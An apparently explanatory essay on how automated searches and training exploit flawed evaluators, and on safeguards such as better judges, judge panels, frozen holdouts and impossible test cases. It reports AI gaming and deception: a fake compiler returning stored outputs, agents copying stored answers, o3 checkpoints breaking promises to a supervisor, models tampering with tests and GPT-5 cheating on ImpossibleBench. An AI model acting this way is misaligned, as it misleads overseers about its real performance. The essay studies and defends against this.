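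The hidden scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The largest task is about 73 times the size of the smallest, which implies a difference of roughly 50 points. Size is only a rough predictor, though, because the fit has an R² of 0.21. Some hidden test sets are also small. One database's set has 11 tests, so a single test moves the score by nine points.

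Changing the search strategy didn't eliminate the gap. Claude Code's gaps were 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Tree search gave Codex its best hidden score but gave OpenCode its largest gap. Longer searches didn't remove the gap either, and for some combinations of agent and strategy it grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated them.

One search for a C compiler selected a program that didn't compile anything, because it scored higher on the visible tests than a real compiler did. The real compiler, an early candidate of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The selected program, a later candidate, recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs for them, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

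### Gaming or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, but few of the programs they inspected contained a deliberate exploit like the fake compiler. The most common failure was more ordinary. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns came from which table. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. A human programmer could easily get a similar result with an unfinished database.

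The reference programs show that the hidden tests can be passed, but not that they are as easy as the visible ones. Another of the project's experiments suggests they are harder. It used Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a different and much larger test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for C compilers and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had optimised it for the visible tests, so gaming them can't explain the 14.5-point gap. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the suite used in its development contained only valid ones.

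The median gap for AIDE's searches on the same task was 55 points. Some of the difference from 14.5 may reflect gaming, but AIDE's compilers were probably also less complete, and we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributed.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents visible tests that combined several features, which should help if the agents had only lacked a reason to make the features work together. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The agents seem to have lacked an incentive on some tasks and the ability on others.

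Changes in the visible and hidden scores during a search are more informative than the final gap between them. Wahi treats a rising score with falling quality as a clear sign that optimisation has gone too far. The fake compiler clearly fits this description, since its visible score rose from 53% to 97% while its hidden score fell from 43% to zero. If both scores rise but the visible one rises faster, the software is improving, though by less than it seems. A builder who relies on the visible score will overestimate the software in both cases, but stopping earlier would have been better only in the first.

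### Does a longer search make it worse?

An appendix to *SpecBench* contains an earlier study that followed searches over 100 steps. In KernelBench, agents speed up short programs for graphics processors. The visible score was how fast each program ran on its own, and the hidden score was how fast a complete model trained with that program inside it. In ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, the visible score used a few instances of each problem and the hidden score the full set.

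The study counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score didn't. By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

This definition also includes honest improvements that are too small to matter. If a program takes up 5% of the training time and becomes twice as fast, the whole training run speeds up by only 2.6%, and a noisy measurement could easily show no gain. On ALE-Bench, the program with the best score on a few instances may have been lucky, which is the winner's curse again. Some of the growth over time is also expected, because more tasks show a visible gain after 100 steps than after 10. Still, the results show that visible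 gains were a poor guide to real ones, and that searching for longer didn't fix this.

A later study from the same company, Weco AI, found that optimisation can also reduce reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a search that rewrites a research agent's code. Each version of the agent worked on a set of tasks and could see only a public score, but the search kept or rejected that version based on a private score. An agent that gamed the public score would tend to do poorly on the private one, so the search would reject it.

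In an eight-day run, the search accepted seven improvements out of 99 proposed rewrites. The experimenters then tested the agents on optimising programs for graphics processors, a kind of task the search hadn't used. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. These rates come from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the fall suggests that more optimisation doesn't always mean more reward hacking, and that the amount depends on the score used to select rewrites.

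### When the search trains the model

If a search puts a misleading instruction into a prompt, the builder can read and delete it. When the search also trains the models' weights, as SIA does, what the model learns about the evaluator is harder to find and may affect its behaviour on other tasks.

Training can also encourage a habit that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated training in which the reward depended only on the quality of each action. An unrelated trait became more common during training when good actions tended to have it, and rarer when bad actions did. It couldn't spread if no action had it to begin with. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could spread in the same way, if models that do this tend to score higher.

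In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested models for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can reward hack without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit with no idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

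Such a model looks the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the experimenters changed what the model believed.

1. They wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what each party wants, never how a model behaves.
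3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the copy taught that the grader prefers the first style uses it 70% of the time, and the other copy uses it 40% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour is 30 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The documents have to give the grader and users opposite preferences because a model taught only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

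Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to the grader's preferences in particular, not to everyone's.

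The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

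The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it received any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. A second task, which puts the model under pressure to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Training that rewards cheating has an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that taught them to tamper with the tests. The average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models seem to have picked up a broader tendency to please the grader.

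When a search trains weights, a high score may depend on the model's beliefs about the evaluator. Held-out tasks can't reveal this if the same evaluator scores them. The evidence that this grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model would normally get.

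## Which safeguards against evaluator errors work?

When the evaluator is a judge, the most obvious safeguard is to make the judge more accurate.

### Improving the judge

Over six rounds, Wahi tried to improve the judge that rated code from 1 to 5. In each round, Wahi compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings for the same 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
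|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Extra reasoning steps to verify the rating | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The four rewrites in rounds 2 to 5 did not improve exact agreement. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only moved the reasons before the score. A language model writes one word after another, so a score that comes first can't depend on the reasons that follow, and the model may then write reasons to fit the score. The new order raised exact agreement by 9.3 points over round 5, but by only 5.6 points, or three directories, over the starting version. Wahi ran each version once, so chance could explain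 a difference of three directories.

The reference ratings are also weak evidence of what people think, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39. Wahi's prompt matched 12 of the 15 human ratings (80%), on a subset used for tuning, but only 51.9% of all 54 ratings. If the 28 matches in the table include those 12, the prompt matched only 16 of the model's 39 ratings. The prompt may have overfitted the small subset, or the model's ratings may differ from those the engineers would have given.

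Larger studies give mixed support for asking judges for reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the reasons usually made judges worse on its easier test set. On the harder set, weaker judges often got much worse, but a few of the strongest did as well or slightly better without reasons.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, sent 129,770 requests to five judges, using three datasets with human ratings. For medical conversations, the official grading prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict. Verdicts from this prompt agreed least with those of physicians, scoring 0.619 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.681 for the plain rubric. The prompts differ in other ways too, and both sample outputs that Han and Kim print in the official format show the verdict first. Their software may only have sorted the fields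 alphabetically, but if the judges really answered in that order, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of putting reasons first.

Han and Kim mainly wanted to know whether a model could repair a rubric without human labels. The model found the clauses on which the five judges disagreed most and rewrote them. For news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with human experts stayed about the same, at 0.50 before and 0.49 after. Rewriting other, randomly chosen clauses gave 0.52. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

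For example, suppose the film pipeline's rubric says an answer must be "well supported". Some judges look for a citation, while others check whether the evidence fits the answer. If the rewritten clause asks for a citation, the judges will agree with each other and all reward wrong answers that cite a source. A model that has seen no human ratings can't determine which reading the experts intended.

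Human-rated examples are more promising. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that representative examples and extra context raised agreement between human and automated graders. More complex rubrics tended to lower it, which may be why Wahi's score limits didn't help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tried rescaling a judge's scores to fit human ratings. With fewer than about 40 rated items, rescaling brought no reliable gain, and the judge did better with human-rated examples in its prompt.

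### Corrections that go out of date

A builder might instead measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. If the judge passes a share t of correct results and a share f of wrong ones, a pipeline with true success rate p gets a judged rate of q = f + (t − f)p. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

This correction works only while t and f stay the same. Suppose they are 0.9 and 0.2 for the original pipeline, which succeeds half the time and gets a judged rate of 55%. A new version also succeeds half the time, but its failures look more convincing, so f rises to 0.3 and the judged rate rises to 60%. Correcting that rate with the old values gives 0.4/0.7 = 57%, which increases the false gain from five points to seven.

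*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on 20 pairs of related coding agents, mostly successive versions. Three judges assessed the agents' patches for 250 software tasks, and the projects' own tests served as the reference. Correcting with the judges' error rates on the old version increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the tests couldn't confirm.

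A search faces the same problem, since each accepted candidate produces new kinds of output. Li therefore recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. But the judge adds little once a builder has those labels. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

### Using several judges

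Averaging several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the average of m judges has an error variance of

s² · (r + (1 − r)/m).

The table shows how much of a single judge's variance remains.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 59% | 67% |
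| 10 | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| No limit | 0% | 39% | 50% |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, limit how much the remaining error can be expected to inflate the score of the best-scoring candidate in a search. Under their assumptions, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v · ln K), where v is the error variance of the judges' average and K is the number of candidates, apart from any error that is the same for all candidates. At r = 0.5, ten judges and 66 candidates give the same limit as one judge and 10 candidates, so a longer search can cancel the benefit of a larger panel.

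Disagreement among judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If ten judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge added three points for its confident tone. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires further assumptions or evidence beyond the scores.

Real judges share many errors, as the eight judges on MATH-500 did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Majority voting scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two more datasets, the best judge beat the panel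 by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

A panel can still be useful, because finding the best single judge requires human labels. In Afrin and Shihab's test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain average chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the best single judge for 7.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges was clearly better than the plain average.

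Weaver, by contrast, gained a great deal from weighting its verifiers. The two results are compatible. The best weighting rules in Afrin and Shihab's test beat the average by only one problem, but a test of that size could easily miss a moderate advantage. Weaver also combined far more verifiers and used some correct answers to set its weights.

### Separating the powers

A builder can also limit the effect of a judge's mistake. In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, no component both proposes a prompt change and applies it.

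1. A critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not write any prompt text.
2. An optimiser drafts a small edit based on that diagnosis. It has no tools and can't run tests.
3. An orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs fixed checks on the draft. The edit may add one example and normally change two instructions. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still specify the same output format.
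4. A judge called the Teacher reads the edit and decides, for instance, whether a new rule would hold beyond the training cases.
5. The orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

If an edit fails a check in step 3, the Teacher can't overrule the rejection. The early steps also use far fewer tokens than testing. In one run with 100 cases, the critic, optimiser and Teacher used about 15,000, while testing used about 45 million.

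Wahi counts 13 rejections in about 50 iterations. In six cases, the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests caught these edits, as it would in almost any search. Three other rejected edits told the agent to use tools, and two added too many examples. At least some of the rejections for extra examples look like false alarms, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one.

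Of the other two rejections, one was for a prompt that had a placeholder where its rubric should have been, and the other was for an agent that had copied a stored answer. But according to Wahi, a person caught the missing rubric after the automatic gate had approved the prompt, so the gates can't have stopped a harmful change in all 13 events. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many bad edits would have survived without these rules or how many good ones the rules blocked. PROCTOR's best held-out gain was 10.5 points, which is two of 19 cases, and no safeguard intervened in that run.

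The evidence for restricting agents' access is stronger. In six suites, agents that could open files from earlier runs found the stored answers and scored 100%. Their scores fell to between 35.3% and 88.9% when the files and tools were removed. Cheating may not explain the whole drop, because four cases in one suite timed out when the agent kept trying to open files it no longer had.

PROCTOR would probably not have stopped an earlier search from deleting the tax rules. The deletion could have passed every fixed check, and it raised the score because the label was wrong. Only the Teacher could have rejected it, and the Teacher is also a judge. When the Teacher rejects an edit, the optimiser receives its objections and may try again up to three times, so the optimiser can learn to get edits past the Teacher without fixing the prompt.

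### Frozen holdouts and impossible tasks

If a suite has at least 20 cases, PROCTOR sets some of them aside before a run begins and never changes the split. The critic, optimiser and Teacher never see these cases. After each iteration, the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on them and issues a warning if the training score rises but this pass rate doesn't. The pass rate doesn't decide whether an edit is kept, so the held-out set is less prone to overfitting than one used to accept or reject edits.

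Most of Wahi's suites were smaller than that and had no holdout. The others, except for the suite with 100 cases, had holdouts of only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the rate by 12 to 25 points. Holdouts that small can reveal a large drop in the rate but not a modest one.

PROCTOR also includes test cases that no legitimate answer can pass. The idea came from the faulty case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. An agent that worked legitimately could pass at most 46 of the 47 cases in that suite, so a score of 47 revealed which agents were reading stored answers. This method works even if nobody knows how the agent cheats.

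A builder should keep an impossible case out of the score and hide it from the proposer, which may otherwise try to fix the "failure" by adding a rule about full stops. The method also misses many faults. For example, an agent that flatters the judge with stock phrases can raise its score on the ordinary cases and still fail the impossible one.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies this principle to sets of programming tasks, with tests that an honest solution can't pass. GPT-5 passed, and therefore cheated on, 54% of the tasks in one set based on SWE-bench. Cheating was less common on shorter programming problems. With several impossible tasks, a builder can compare how often candidates cheat and is less likely to miss one that cheats only sometimes. If a candidate cheats on 54% of such tasks, the builder has about a 50% chance of catching it with one task and a 98% chance with five independent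 ones.

### Making each edit pass a test

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the proposer must list the tasks each edit should fix and the tasks it might break before the results arrive. The next round compares both lists with the results and undoes edits that didn't work. The proposer can write only to the harness, so it can't weaken the tests or switch to a stronger model.

| Prediction | Share that came true | Share of actual changes foreseen |
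|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| Tasks the edit would break | 11.8% | 11.1% |

The proposer was right 33.7% of the time when it predicted which tasks an edit would fix, about five times the 6.5% expected from random guesses across all 89 tasks. A fairer comparison is with random guesses among the failing tasks, since an edit can fix only those. The published rates imply about six fixes per round, so if about 25 tasks were failing, such guesses would be right 23% of the time.

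The proposer predicted only one in nine of the tasks that its edits broke, so a builder can't safely save money by retesting only the tasks it listed. Its predictions are a useful record of why it made each edit, but they don't show that the finished harness works on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search hadn't used, the finished harness solved 75.6% of 500 tasks and the original solved 75.2%. The difference is only two tasks, but the finished harness used 12% fewer tokens.

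*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a stricter rule for accepting changes. The model that runs the tasks also proposes edits to its own harness, based on failures in one group of tasks. The search tests each edit on that group and on a second group whose traces are never used to propose edits. It accepts the edit only if neither group's score falls and at least one rises.

All nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks improved both on tasks the proposer saw, by an average of 17.9 points, and on tasks it didn't see, by an average of 16.6. The largest gains are too big to be luck. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several applications, GLM-5 rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on the unseen tasks. The smallest gain, from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, amounts to one more success in 66 attempts.

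Zhang and colleagues call the second group held out, but its scores decide which edits survive, so it is a second selection set. An edit with no effect can also pass by luck, and will do so roughly a quarter to a third of the time if chance moves the two scores independently. The search then merges all the accepted edits, and the published procedure doesn't test the merged harness before adopting it. That test matters because gains measured separately may not add up. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, three parts of the harness gained 11.1 points in total when tested separately, but the full harness gained only 7.3.

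A third group of tasks, kept for the final test, would correct the measurement. An example in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of the field, uses 12 tasks to develop the harness, 8 to choose among versions and 40 others for the final test. Half of those 40 come from a different software project. This arrangement would still miss any error that the evaluator makes on all three groups.

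### What human review adds and costs

People can supply evidence that doesn't share the judges' errors. In Kohli's datasets, the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. People can also settle what an ambiguous rubric was supposed to mean.

A single reviewer isn't enough for difficult judgments. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts which of two AI-written research reports was better. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, while a judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs. The sample is small, but it shows that when one expert disagrees with a judge, the disagreement may be weak evidence of which one is right.

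People agree more when success is easier to see. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of phone tasks and marked each as a success or a failure. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. Each of the 931 recordings still required two to four annotators, plus discussion of the disagreements.

Human review of every candidate is too expensive for most searches. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for all their judge requests, or about 0.2 cents each. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs five minutes per output, each review costs $5. Checking 20 versions of the film pipeline on 200 questions each would cost $20,000. Checking only the original and the winner on 80 questions each would cost $800. The reviewer shouldn't know which version produced which answer.

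If the two versions' results differ on a fifth of those questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Like a small audit set, the review can therefore detect only a large false gain.

A search can also exploit human evaluators. Li cites research in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Reviewers are therefore more useful for checking the result of a search than for scoring its candidates. The quickest check is to read the winning prompt beside the original, which takes minutes regardless of the number of tasks. An attentive reader would notice a missing rubric or a deleted tax rule.
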